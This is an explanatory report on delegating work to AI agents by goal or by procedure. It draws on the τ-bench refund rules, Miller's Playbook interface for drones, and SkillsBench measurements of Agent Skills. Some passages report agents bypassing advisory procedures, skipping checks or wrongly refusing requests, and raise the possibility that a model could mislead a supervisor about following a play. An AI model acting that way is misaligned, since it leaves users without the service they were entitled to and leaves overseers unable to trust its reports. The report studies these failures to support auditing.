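# Predefined plays and open-ended goals in delegating work to AI agents

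## What it means to delegate by procedure or by goal

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses a tool call, such as a database search or a payment, reads the result, and chooses the next call until the task ends. The harness is the software that runs this loop and supplies the model's tools, files and instructions. People delegate work to agents mainly by either stating the result they want and leaving the means to the agent, or naming a prewritten procedure for it to carry out. Much of the advice to developers assumes that a procedure makes an agent more predictable and easier to audit, but leaves it unable to handle situations the procedure's author didn't foresee. How far this is true is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the kind of procedure.

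### One refund request, delegated twice

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants a refund for a water bottle. The shop's manager could tell the agent, "Settle this customer's refund request fairly." He knows what result he hopes for and which tools the agent has, and so roughly the worst it could do. But he doesn't know whether the agent will check who the customer is, whether it will look up the order before offering anything, or how it will interpret "fairly."

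He could instead name a procedure for returns. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a full set of rules for an imaginary shop, with a procedure for returns. The agent must first establish the customer's identity from an email address, or from a name and postcode, even if she has already given her user number. It must check that the order's status is "delivered". The customer confirms the order number, the items and a payment method, and the refund may go only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Before it changes the database, the agent must list what it is about to do and wait for the customer to say yes.

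A manager who delegates by procedure knows in advance which questions the customer will be asked and where the money can go. He doesn't know whether she will get it, because that depends on facts nobody has looked up yet. If she wants something outside the agent's powers, the agent must hand her over to a human. The manager can predict all this only if the agent does what the document prescribes.

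### Skills, runbooks and workflows

Written procedures go by several names. The US environmental regulator, the EPA (2001), describes an organisation's standard operating procedure, or SOP, in *Guidance for Preparing Standard Operating Procedures* as a set of written instructions for a routine or repetitive activity. A runbook is a similar document for computer systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines it in *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* as a documented process for reaching a specific outcome, and at its simplest as a checklist. A skill is a newer format made for agents. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* describes it as a folder that the agent loads when a task seems to match. The folder contains an instruction file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts and reference documents. In this report, a "play" is any procedure that a person or an agent can call by name.

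People use "workflow" both for any sequence of steps and for a particular kind of software. The strict sense comes from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. They define a workflow as a system in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The programmer Simon Willison, in a short note also titled *Building effective agents*, praised the post for defining "agent" clearly, since most people who use the word assume that everyone else shares their definition.

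A workflow in this sense can still use a model for some of the reasoning, as long as the model doesn't choose the next step. For the water bottle, program code could ask for the email address, fetch the order and stop if the status isn't "delivered". A model could then read the customer's message to work out which item she means, and the code would then ask for confirmation.

Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they offer predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can foresee the number of steps or hard-code a path. But the kind of task evidently doesn't settle the choice, because refunds appear in its examples of both. One of the workflows in its post routes refund requests to a specialised process, and one of the post's two showcase uses for agents is customer support, where the agent's actions include refunds.

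Microsoft recommends skills for turning multi-step tasks into "repeatable, auditable workflows". Further down the same page, it explains that the AI decides how to execute a skill's instructions, and that developers who need to guarantee which steps run, and in what order, should use a workflow instead. These two pieces of advice conflict if "workflow" strictly means a fixed sequence of steps. A skill is mostly text that a model reads, so whether it makes the model's behaviour repeatable can't be inferred from the format's name and has to be measured.

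### Five ways to instruct a subordinate

The choice between a goal and a procedure is older than language models. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, a 2005 paper on unmanned military vehicles, started from how human supervisors direct human subordinates and distinguished five methods of delegation. Each puts a different duty on the subordinate. Here they are with the refund request filled in:

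| Method | Applied to the refund request | The agent's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Settle this request fairly today." | Achieve it by any means available, or report failure |
| Full or partial plan | "Identify the customer, check the order, get a yes, then pay." | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Negative constraint | "Never discuss another customer's order." | Avoid the forbidden act or state, or report that it can't |
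| Positive constraint | "Send the money to the original payment method." | Perform the act or reach the state, or report that it can't |
| Priorities, stated as a policy | "Keeping a loyal customer matters more than the price of a bottle." | Choose whatever does best by those priorities |

A subordinate who follows a plan has done its job even if the result is bad, and whoever wrote the plan is responsible for that result. An agent given a goal is responsible for the result, and by default nobody has ruled out any way of reaching it. For example, an agent that refunds the right sum without checking the customer's identity has met a goal that specifies only the refund, but has broken a plan that requires the check.

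Miller meant the methods as building blocks to combine, and his paper offers them with prototypes and no trials on human operators, so they are best taken as a classification. As a classification they work well on modern material. The shop rules that Yao and colleagues wrote are a mixture. Identity first, then details, then confirmation is a partial plan. The ban on helping with any other user's affairs is a negative constraint, and the rule about payment methods is a positive one. The goal comes from the customer during the conversation. What the shop rules lack is the fifth method, for nothing in them ranks the shop's losses against a customer's goodwill. (Yao and colleagues call the whole document a "policy", which is not Miller's sense of the word.)

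Goals usually come with constraints, as in "Settle this fairly, but spend no more than fifty dollars and ask me before you close her account." Plays, in turn, can leave many details to the agent. In one of Miller's prototypes, a planning tool known as a Playbook, the operator could pick a mission by name, supply a few essentials such as the target and the home base, and leave the rest of the plan to the software. Goals and plays are therefore better thought of as differing in degree, according to how many of the steps the person delegating fixes beforehand rather than leaving to the agent. Microsoft describes a similar range in its guidance on workflows, from a single agent whose model picks every step to a pipeline with no model in it, and reports that most production systems combine the two approaches.

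Miller's argument for stating priorities also bears on the drawbacks of procedures. Supervisors sometimes have to give instructions long in advance, for circumstances nobody can anticipate. A ranking of outcomes is then more useful than a list of actions. If a refund procedure fails to cover a case, a sentence stating the shop's top priority may fill the gap better than another step would.

### Advisory and enforced procedures

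The number of steps an author has fixed is a separate matter from who controls their order while the agent works, and most of the confusion about procedures comes from conflating the two. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, call a breakdown of a task into steps advisory if the model controls the sequence, and enforced if software outside the model does. An agent that has the whole refund procedure in its instructions can follow it, reorder it or skip a step. An agent that receives each step from a server only after reporting on the previous one has much less room to deviate.

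The same written procedure can be advisory or enforced. AWS's *REL08-BP01 Use runbooks for standard activities such as deployment* advises operators to start with a manual process that works and then put it into code, which turns an advisory runbook into an enforced one. With language models, developers usually stop at the advisory stage. According to *Compile, Then Page* (2026), a study of agents that follow SOPs, developers mostly paste the entire procedure into the prompt, and as a result the agents skip checks, act too early and wrongly refuse requests.

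Software can also enforce some of a procedure's rules and not others. In τ-bench, the tool that exchanges a delivered item returns an error if the replacement is out of stock or if the customer's gift card can't cover the difference in price, so the agent can't break those rules. But the rule that the customer must first agree exists only in writing. The tool takes an order number, two lists of items and a payment method, so it can't check whether she was asked. A manager who reads the rule book can't tell which rules are enforced and which are advisory without also reading the code.

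Schabert and Peters gave four models the same procedures, either whole in the prompt, where they were advisory, or step by step from a server, which enforced them. On a task that involved vetting businesses, 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the advisory procedure, compared with 0 to 8 percent when the steps were enforced. Part of that drop is built into the method, as they acknowledge, because the server withholds each step until the agent has dealt with the one before. Still, the predictability of agents under an enforced procedure is little evidence about how they will behave with a skill, which is advisory, and a failure of skills is not evidence against workflows.

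### Success, predictability, auditability and coverage

When someone claims that procedures make agents "more reliable", the claim could be about any of four things.

Success means that the task ends in the right state. Yao and colleagues measure it by comparing the shop's database after the conversation with the one correct version, and by checking that the agent told the customer any facts they needed. They note that an agent can pass this test after issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent. They also measure how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task, but this too measures results and not the steps the agent took. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its rate of succeeding on all of eight attempts was under 25 percent. Current models are far stronger, but one that succeeds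 once may still not succeed every time.

Predictability here refers to the route an agent takes, and it has two parts. Adherence is how fully a run carries out the steps that the procedure prescribes. Path consistency is the share of runs that follow the most common sequence of tool calls. An agent with only a goal has no prescribed steps to adhere to, but its paths may still be consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "predictability" differently in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its chances of being right. Their term "trajectory consistency" is closer to the meaning here. They ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

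That result is easier to interpret because each comparison held the task fixed, whereas Schabert and Peters ran each task once and compared paths across the different tasks in a domain. A low figure in their study can mean only that different customers have different problems, and a procedure with many branches should produce many paths. Rabanser and colleagues value a fixed route where auditors need to reproduce a process, but allow that it may be unwelcome in open-ended creative work.

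Auditability is how well an outsider can check the work before or after the run. Before the run, a reviewer can read a procedure and object to a specific step. With a goal, the reviewer has only one sentence and the list of tools to read. After the run, both kinds of delegation can leave a complete log of tool calls. If the agent was given a procedure, an auditor can compare the log with it. If the agent was given a goal, the auditor has to judge case by case whether its actions were acceptable.

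Coverage is the range of tasks that a way of delegating can handle. It tends to be hard to see in benchmarks for procedures, because somebody has usually already written a procedure for each task.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A shop receives 100 refund requests. Ninety are ordinary, and ten are of kinds that nobody planned for, such as a request from the executor of a customer who has died. The shop tries two systems on the same 100 requests. The first, an agent with a goal, takes on all 100 and settles 94 correctly. In 40 of those 94 it never checks who is asking, and the results are correct only because the customers happen to be honest. Only 25 of its runs follow its most common sequence of tool calls. The second, a workflow, passes the ten unusual requests to a person and takes the other 90 through the same steps in the same order. It settles 81 correctly and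 gets nine wrong because the model inside it mistakes which item the customer means.

The agent scores higher than the workflow on success, 94 to 81, and on coverage, but the workflow scores higher on path consistency, 100 percent to 25. If the shop counts only refunds that were both correct and properly checked, which is roughly what Schabert and Peters call grounded success, the workflow leads 81 to 54.

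If the workflow's author types 300 days for the refund period instead of 30, adherence and path consistency stay perfect while the shop pays claims it should refuse. The author's error repeats in every run it affects, but it sits in a single line that a reviewer could have caught before the first customer wrote in.

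## The Playbook interface and tests of plays that did not fit

If someone types 300 days instead of 30 into a refund workflow, it will accept refunds for 300 days because nothing checks the number before the workflow reaches customers. Around 2000, engineers who worked on military drones built a delegation system, Playbook, that added a check at this stage. An operator called a procedure by name, and a planning program tested whether the procedure could work and filled in whatever the operator had left out.

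Miller, Funk and colleagues built the Playbook interface because drones needed too many people to control them. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002), they report that a single drone over Afghanistan occupied four or five controllers, who did much of their work by joystick. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more aircraft. Nobody can steer that many by joystick at once, so the researchers borrowed an idea from team sports. A quarterback in American football calls out a short name, and his teammates run a pattern they have all learned. He can be that brief because they agree on what the name means and he trusts them to adapt the pattern to what the other team does.

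### A task tree that operator and planner share

In Playbook, the learned pattern is a shared task model, a tree of the tasks that the aircraft can perform. One simplified tree starts with "Perform Mission", which branches into types of mission such as "Ground Attack". A ground attack then branches into flying in (ingress), attacking the target, flying out (egress) and, optionally, suppressing the enemy's defences. The tree also holds rules about order and choice. Take-off comes before everything else. Assembly is optional, but it must happen before the aircraft fly to the objective. A mission that suppresses defences must use one of three methods: artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack.

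The operator's screen and the planning program share the same tree. When the operator picks "Ground Attack", the planner receives that exact item and its subtasks, so it never has to interpret a phrase.

A play of this kind allows more variation than the word "procedure" suggests. "Ground Attack" leaves two options for assembling and four for defences (no suppression, or one of the three methods), which makes eight possible outlines for a mission before anyone picks a route, a speed or an aircraft. If a planner used all eight equally often, path consistency would be 12.5 percent, even though every flight adhered to the play. The operator can't predict the exact sequence, but she can predict that the aircraft will stay within the range of behaviour that the name covers.

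To delegate, she narrows the tree down, selecting tasks and filling in their parameters until the software has enough to do the rest. She never narrows it completely. Miller and colleagues imagine a plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, which would be out of date long before take-off. In practice, only the records of missions already flown are fully specified, so anyone who reviews a plan before the flight is reading a partial one.

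### "Airfield Denial" in five selections

One early prototype was for planning missions on the ground, with simulated uncrewed aircraft. It offered three plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses. An operator who wanted the second would proceed roughly like this:

1. She selects "Airfield Denial". The tree supplies ingress, attack and egress, and offers the suppression of air defences as an optional extra.
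2. She gives four locations that the play requires: a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She picks each item from a menu and then clicks on a map, so the software already has a meaning for the click.
3. If she likes, she chooses the aircraft by moving them into a separate area of the screen. Otherwise the planner chooses.
4. If she wants more control, she opens "Ingress" and decides whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed, limits their altitude on take-off, or sets waypoints.
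5. She presses "Finish Plan". The planner completes the plan and keeps everything she specified, or it reports why no such plan is possible, for instance because the target lies beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

In the extreme case, a workable plan took as few as five selections.

The planner uses hierarchical task planning to break each task into smaller and smaller subtasks until the flight software can execute them, and constraint propagation to work out which options each choice rules out elsewhere. For example, reaching a distant target might use up fuel that another subtask would have needed. The menus can then grey out the options that no longer work. During the flight, a separate component adjusts the plan from moment to moment.

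"Feasible" here means only that the plan can reach its declared end with the available resources. The planner can detect a target that is out of range, but not a wrong airfield that is within range. A refund period of 300 days is a similar error, because the shop can carry it out. Miller and colleagues deliberately left some decisions to a person, often requiring the operator to designate the target even where planning software might have been able to choose one.

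The prototype also gave the operator no way to write a fourth top-level play. She couldn't state a goal either, as Miller pointed out three years later, because the tree contained actions and not outcomes. She could order an airfield-denial mission but couldn't ask for the destruction of a given airfield by whatever means worked best. A prohibition such as "do not fly through this valley" would have needed changes to the software.

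### What a short command leaves out

Miller and colleagues argued that a shared task model gives an operator the flexibility that a commander has with well-trained pilots. She can specify the details herself when she has time, or only the essentials when she is in a hurry or trusts the software. They based this argument on analogy and earlier research, and said they didn't yet have a simulation rich enough to test the benefits on people.

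Miller (2014) explains in *Trust and Delegation* that using this flexibility takes the operator time and effort. Calling a play is very quick, but every further instruction adds work. Reviewing or negotiating a plan adds more still, although the operator then understands better what will happen and may get a better plan. Skipping these steps saves time but gives up control. In an example from the 2002 paper, a pilot orders an uncrewed wingman only to "reconnoiter" an area, which leaves the drone free to take any path at any speed. The operator also has to learn the plays before using them.

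A short command relies on unstated assumptions. Miller's example is the "Hail Mary", a play in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws long to one of them. Endless variations count as a Hail Mary, but a running play doesn't, even if it gains as much ground. No captain has to tell his players not to shoot their opponents, because everyone on the field shares the conventions of the society outside it. Miller calls this unspoken layer the "backplane". Machines have had only parts of it, such as drones that fly to a set point if they lose their control signal, or raise an alert when fuel runs low. Miller wanted plays to make more use of such defaults, for example by warning the pilot before she launches a play that would run the fuel down.

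How much detail the operator specifies is separate from how much the software may do without asking her. In early Playbooks, the software's authority was largely constant. It made a plan and submitted it for approval, either before starting or while carrying it out. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, proposed seven levels of authority instead. From highest to lowest, the software acts without having to report, acts and reports, acts unless the operator overrides it, acts only after she approves, recommends a plan, only comments on her plan, or has no part in the task.

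An operator could mix these levels within one play. Miller's example is "Overfly target", which sends a drone to take images of a target. The operator might require her approval for how the drone gets airborne, leave the flight to the target entirely to the software, and let the software only make recommendations about the photograph. The shop rules in τ-bench also require approval at one step, but from the customer rather than the manager.

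### When no play fits

All of this assumes that some play suits the situation. By 2011, Playbook's developers had run three experiments, sponsored by the US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate, on what they called "non-optimal play environments". In these, the operator has no play for what she needs, or only a poorly fitting one. The developers already had evidence that plays help in the situations they were designed for, and were more interested in how operators perform outside those situations.

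The developers worried about four problems. An operator may grow complacent and stop checking a play that has worked fifty times. She may expect it to behave as usual when circumstances have changed. She may get out of practice at doing the job without it. Or she may show automation bias, which means deferring to the software despite other evidence. The developers took these risks seriously enough to run experiments, but that doesn't show that their operators had these problems.

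Plays can fail to fit in several ways, some much easier to notice than others. The table sorts a few of them by what would alert the operator. Miller and his colleagues describe most of these cases, but the wrong-airfield case is hypothetical.

| The misfit | Example | What alerts the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No play exists | She needs a fourth kind of mission and the menu offers three | The menu |
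| The play needs more than is available | The target lies beyond fuel range | The planner's report |
| Part of the play is superfluous | The play begins with take-off, but the drone is already flying | Nothing, unless the software tracks the current situation |
| Conditions change after launch | A headwind or an equipment failure | Monitoring during the flight |
| The play works but serves the wrong end | She picked the wrong airfield | Her own checking |

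The 2002 prototype could fully handle only the first two of these. In 2005, Miller still listed the superfluous take-off as a current challenge and wrote that a real-time system would have to monitor continually.

Complacency does little harm when the planner flags a problem, but far more in the wrong-airfield case, where only the operator can catch the error. Lost practice matters most when no play exists. Playbook reduces that problem because the operator can in principle build a mission from smaller tasks in the tree, one waypoint at a time if necessary. She would become slower long before she became unable to do the task.

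Whether plays save time overall then depends on how often they fit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fitting play saves an operator four minutes, while an ill-fitting one delays her by six because she tries it first and then does the job slowly by hand. Plays would save time overall only if they fit in more than six cases out of ten. A trial in which every situation has its own play cannot measure the time lost to ill-fitting ones.

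NASA's early work on plays is open to this objection. Its researchers were studying airliners with one pilot instead of two, and they built a ground station from which an operator, similar to an airline dispatcher, could support that pilot. The first version had 13 plays for various scripted events. Selecting a play started a planning program with preset weights, which in effect stored priorities inside a procedure. Because the plays were written for those events, they were more or less bound to fit them. They show that plays can organise the work between an operator and a planner, but they give little evidence of how plays would handle unscripted events.

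NASA also studied Playbook delegation for drone crews. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) explored it alongside new sensor tools because they were concerned that managing several drones at once increases an operator's workload and weakens their grasp of the situation.

### Twenty pilots and an automated co-pilot

Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa had twenty pilots evaluate a Playbook interface for single-pilot flying. In a flight simulator, an "autonomous teammate" took over part of the missing co-pilot's work. The pilots could call plays and modify them together with this system to divide up the tasks during the flight.

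The trial's purposes included getting pilots' reactions after hands-on experience, comparing the experience with flying alongside a human, and checking a set of 33 requirements for such systems. The researchers had developed these requirements from documents and from interviews with four licensed pilots.

Tokadlı and Dorneich report in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming* that the pilots found they had become supervisors. The pilots were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible, and because they could, they didn't think their workload would rise much above that of a two-pilot cockpit. They relied on the Playbook interface to see what the automated co-pilot was doing and why, and they preferred to work with it through that interface.

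The pilots liked the co-pilot itself less. They wanted it to take a fuller part in decisions and communicate more like a human colleague. Some struggled to see how it differed from ordinary automation. A few changed their minds about working with such a system after trying it, but the pilots still preferred a human co-pilot.

These opinions are valuable for judging whether pilots would accept the arrangement, but they are weak evidence on whether plays make flying safer or more predictable. A pilot's feeling that her workload would be manageable doesn't show what she would do when the play is wrong. Her willingness to hand over as much as possible could also lead to complacency and lost practice, and a simulator trial is probably too short to show either.

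The pilots' use of the screen to follow the co-pilot's work is easier to connect with measured performance. In a separate trial on a simulated Mars station, Tokadlı and Dorneich gave 44 participants a software assistant. One version reported through a single text and audio window, and the other also displayed its actions graphically throughout the interface. Participants resolved problems faster with the single window during quiet periods, but faster with the fuller display when they were busy. The assistant wasn't a Playbook, so the trial didn't test plays, but it suggests that seeing what the software is doing can save a supervisor time during busy periods.

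### A play without a task tree

A skill for a language-model agent looks much like one of Playbook's plays. In both, the user supplies the particulars and the agent works out the rest. But Playbook's planner was conventional software that worked on a fixed tree. It should produce the same plan whenever the tree, instructions and circumstances are the same, and it can't add a task that the tree lacks. A model that reads a skill may interpret "check the order" differently on two occasions, and it can call any tool the harness gives it, even one the skill doesn't mention.

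The planner also had to follow the operator's stipulations or report that it couldn't. An agent given an advisory procedure doesn't have to do either, as the bypassed steps in Schabert and Peters's runs showed.

Language models have a clear advantage because they bring much more of Miller's backplane with them. Miller describes a quarterback who can't throw the Hail Mary pass his captain called and runs instead, because he knows that the point is to gain ground. A language model can improvise in this way where a classical planner would stop and report a problem, so it can handle more situations. But an operator whose menu lacks a suitable play knows that she must take over, while a manager whose agent lacks a suitable skill may receive finished work without being alerted to the gap.

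In 2014, Miller described it as an advantage of machines that, "to date at least", they never deliberately misled a supervisor into thinking they were following instructions while they pursued other ends. That was a safe assumption about a constraint planner, but it isn't one about a language model, so supervisors need to check the log when an agent says it followed the play.

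## Agent Skills and what SkillsBench measured

A skill is advisory, so the model decides whether to open it and how closely to follow it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills and found that skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. That is a large gain, but it is weak evidence about whether the agents became more predictable.

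### How an agent loads a skill

The only file every skill must contain is SKILL.md. It begins with a name and a description, and the rest, the body, holds the instructions. An invented one for the shop that sold the water bottle might look like this:

```
---
name: process-return
description: Refunds delivered orders. Use when a customer
  wants to send an item back.
---
1. Identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode.
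2. Fetch the order. If it isn't marked "delivered", stop.
3. If the item was a gift, read references/gifts.md.
4. Run scripts/refund_sum.py to work out the amount.
5. Tell the customer the amount and where it will go.
   Wait for a yes, then pay.
```

The agent reads a skill in stages:

1. When a session starts, the harness shows the model the name and description of every installed skill. An article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly puts the cost at about 100 tokens (fragments of words) per skill, so a shop with fifty skills would use about 5,000.
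2. A customer writes that she wants to return a leaking bottle. The model compares her message with the descriptions and, if it thinks "process-return" fits, loads the body.
3. It works through the instructions, opening gifts.md only if the bottle was a gift.
4. It runs the script without reading the code, and uses the sum that comes back.

The model could depart from this sequence by handling the request without loading the skill, or by loading the skill and then ignoring part of it.

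Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, point out that a skill's author can't fix the first problem by improving the body, because the model chooses from the name and description alone. A miss also becomes more likely when a job needs several skills. If an agent needs four and has an independent 60 percent chance of loading each, it will load all four only about 13 percent of the time.

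Agents do not always follow the skills they read. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, tested three models on skills with contradictory contents. The agents read the skill in 97.1 percent of runs, but the three models failed by following the contradiction in 30, 24 and 12 percent of runs. The model with the lowest figure often recovered from the bad instruction, but the same freedom would let it skip the identity check in a good skill.

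An auditor can see from the log whether the agent opened a skill. If it didn't, no log entry marks the omission, so she has to notice it herself and judge whether the agent should have opened the skill.

### A year of adoption

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. On 22 October 2026 the standard moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, where a committee from several companies will guide it. In *Agent Skills: Sharing Team Expertise Across AI Agents*, Angie Jones (2026) announced the move for the foundation and reported that the format had support from more than 70 agent platforms, over a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations.

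These numbers show that people find skills easy to share, but not how often an agent uses an installed skill or whether using it improves the agent's work.

### The same tasks with and without skills

Each SkillsBench task comes with its data, a sealed computing environment, a set of skills that reviewers have checked, and a program that tests the result. In one task, the agent has to find which measuring stations on American rivers face a flood risk. The instruction never mentions a skill. Only half the runs include the folder of skills, and the task is otherwise identical.

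Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness. Most used OpenHands, an open-source harness, and three used a model maker's own harness (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI). Each pairing attempted each task three times under each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. All 18 did better with skills, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows results for nine of the pairings and the average for all 18.

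| Harness and model | Passed without skills (%) | Passed with skills (%) | Gain (points) | Normalized gain (%) | Runs that opened a task skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 | 99.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 | 92.0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 31.9 | 68.2 |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 74.3 |
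| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 | 38.7 | 90.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 54.0 |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 | 76.2 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 20.5 | 70.5 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 46.4 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 72.6 |

Normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieved:

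g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

GPT-5.5 in OpenHands passed 51.5 percent without skills, so it could have gained at most 48.5 points. It gained 15.8, for a normalized gain of 32.6 percent (15.8 / 48.5). MiniMax M2.7 gained one point more, but it started from 18.1 percent and had 81.9 points available, so its normalized gain is 20.5 percent. This measure makes small gains look large when the starting score is high. An agent that went from 95 to 97 percent would have a normalized gain of 40 percent.

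These gains probably don't carry over fully to an ordinary skill on an ordinary task, because Li and colleagues selected both in the skills' favour. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected any that showed no measurable difference. The skills came from the top quarter by the researchers' own quality score and averaged 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario. The selection doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the 16.6-point gain is an estimate of what good skills do for tasks that need them.

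The gain is also concentrated in a few tasks. The ten that benefited most improved by 67 points on average and account for nearly half of the total gain. The average gain for the other 77 works out to about ten points.

In several of these ten, the skill supplied a specific fact about method that the agent was unlikely to work out for itself. The flood skill, for instance, specified the statistical distribution that American government hydrologists use and included the function calls to fit it. Agents without it mostly improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. With the skill, the pass rate rose from 1.9 to 68.5 percent.

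### Subject, number and length

Skills helped in all eight subject areas, though by very different amounts:

| Area | Gain (points) | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 14 |
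| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to what models already know. Software engineering is well covered in training data, so a skill adds less there than in, say, seismology. The flood example fits this explanation, but some areas are too small to rank with confidence.

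A separate cybersecurity experiment shows how uncertain such figures can be. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports on 180 runs of an agent in hacking contests and estimates the benefit of skills at 8.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6.8 to 24.6. That range includes both zero and the 18.9 points from SkillsBench. The paper's proposed explanation is that skills matter less when the environment itself gives the agent rich feedback on its actions.

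Tasks with the most material gained the least. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but those with four or more gained only 10.1. From the shortest text to the longest, the four length groups gained 19.0, 21.5, 14.5 and 0.7 points.

SkillsBench compared short and long skills on different tasks, and the group with the longest skills has only five tasks. The tasks may therefore explain the difference, so the result doesn't establish that skill writers should shorten their skills. The order of the two best groups also depends on the measure. The second group had more room to improve because it started from a pass rate of only 19.8 percent, and the shortest skills rank first by normalized gain, at roughly 30 percent to 27.

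### Skills that stayed closed

Across the 18 pairings, agents opened at least one of the task's own skills in 72.6 percent of the runs where those skills were available. In the other runs, they read none of them, even though the plays suited the task. Lee and colleagues cite related evidence from public code repositories, where about 26 percent of sampled skills had no description to help a model choose them. Agents sometimes skipped the skills in SkillsBench even though those are better labelled.

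Li and colleagues conclude that discovery usually isn't the bottleneck, and some of their figures support this. Claude Opus 4.7 opened skills less often in Claude Code than in OpenHands, yet it passed 61.2 percent of the time in Claude Code and 53.1 percent in OpenHands.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, though, it looks very much like one. The agent opened a task skill in 54 percent of runs and passed 68.7 percent of those. The pass rate for the other runs works out to about 34 percent, almost exactly its pass rate when it had no skills to open. The comparison isn't clean, because the agent may have skipped skills more often on harder tasks. In Google's own harness, the same model opened skills in 90.4 percent of runs, and its overall pass rate was eight percentage points higher.

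A company that tests a skill in one harness therefore can't assume it will work equally well in another, even with the same model. Adding skills can also raise or lower token use. In OpenHands, Opus 4.7 used about 40 percent fewer tokens per run with skills, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than twice as many.

### The 13 tasks that got worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents passed less often with skills than without. Li and colleagues compared the records of paired runs and found three causes:

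- The skill prescribed a heavy procedure where a simpler one would have done. This happened on a task about adaptive cruise control, where the skill favoured an elaborate optimisation method.
- The skill replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken on its own, as in a task about scheduling exams.
- The skill sent the agent to a tool or format that it couldn't debug when something went wrong. One example is a task on detecting stolen data in network traffic.

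In all three, the skill gave a single correct method and didn't say when to avoid it or what to do if it failed. Li and colleagues propose that skill authors state a skill's expected cost, its limits and a lighter fallback. Playbook's planner could calculate that a target was beyond fuel range, but a skill's author has to foresee such problems and write them down.

The explanations are plausible, but the losses they explain are small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is four fewer passes, and some of the 13 tasks lost only one. Differences this small could easily be chance. SkillsBench is better evidence of how a skill can do harm than of how often that happens, especially since reviewers had already removed tasks on which skills made no difference.

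### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also asked whether agents could do without human authors. One agent inspected the task and wrote a skill without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only that skill. They tried this with the three makers' own harnesses, and every pairing did worse than it had with no skill:

| Harness and model | No skill (%) | Self-written skill (%) | Curated skill (%) |
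|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Part of the deficit comes from the set-up, not from badly written skills. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs the researchers examined, the second agent never looked at the skill. In Claude Code, the two agents shared a single trial, and writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task.

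But when agents did read these skills, some repeated mistakes that the skills presented as fact. One skill, for measuring a scanned object, gave the scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both agents that received it ran the script without question and reported the same wrong mass, off by a factor of about a thousand, so consistent behaviour is not always desirable. Li and colleagues later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the case less clear-cut than it first appeared.

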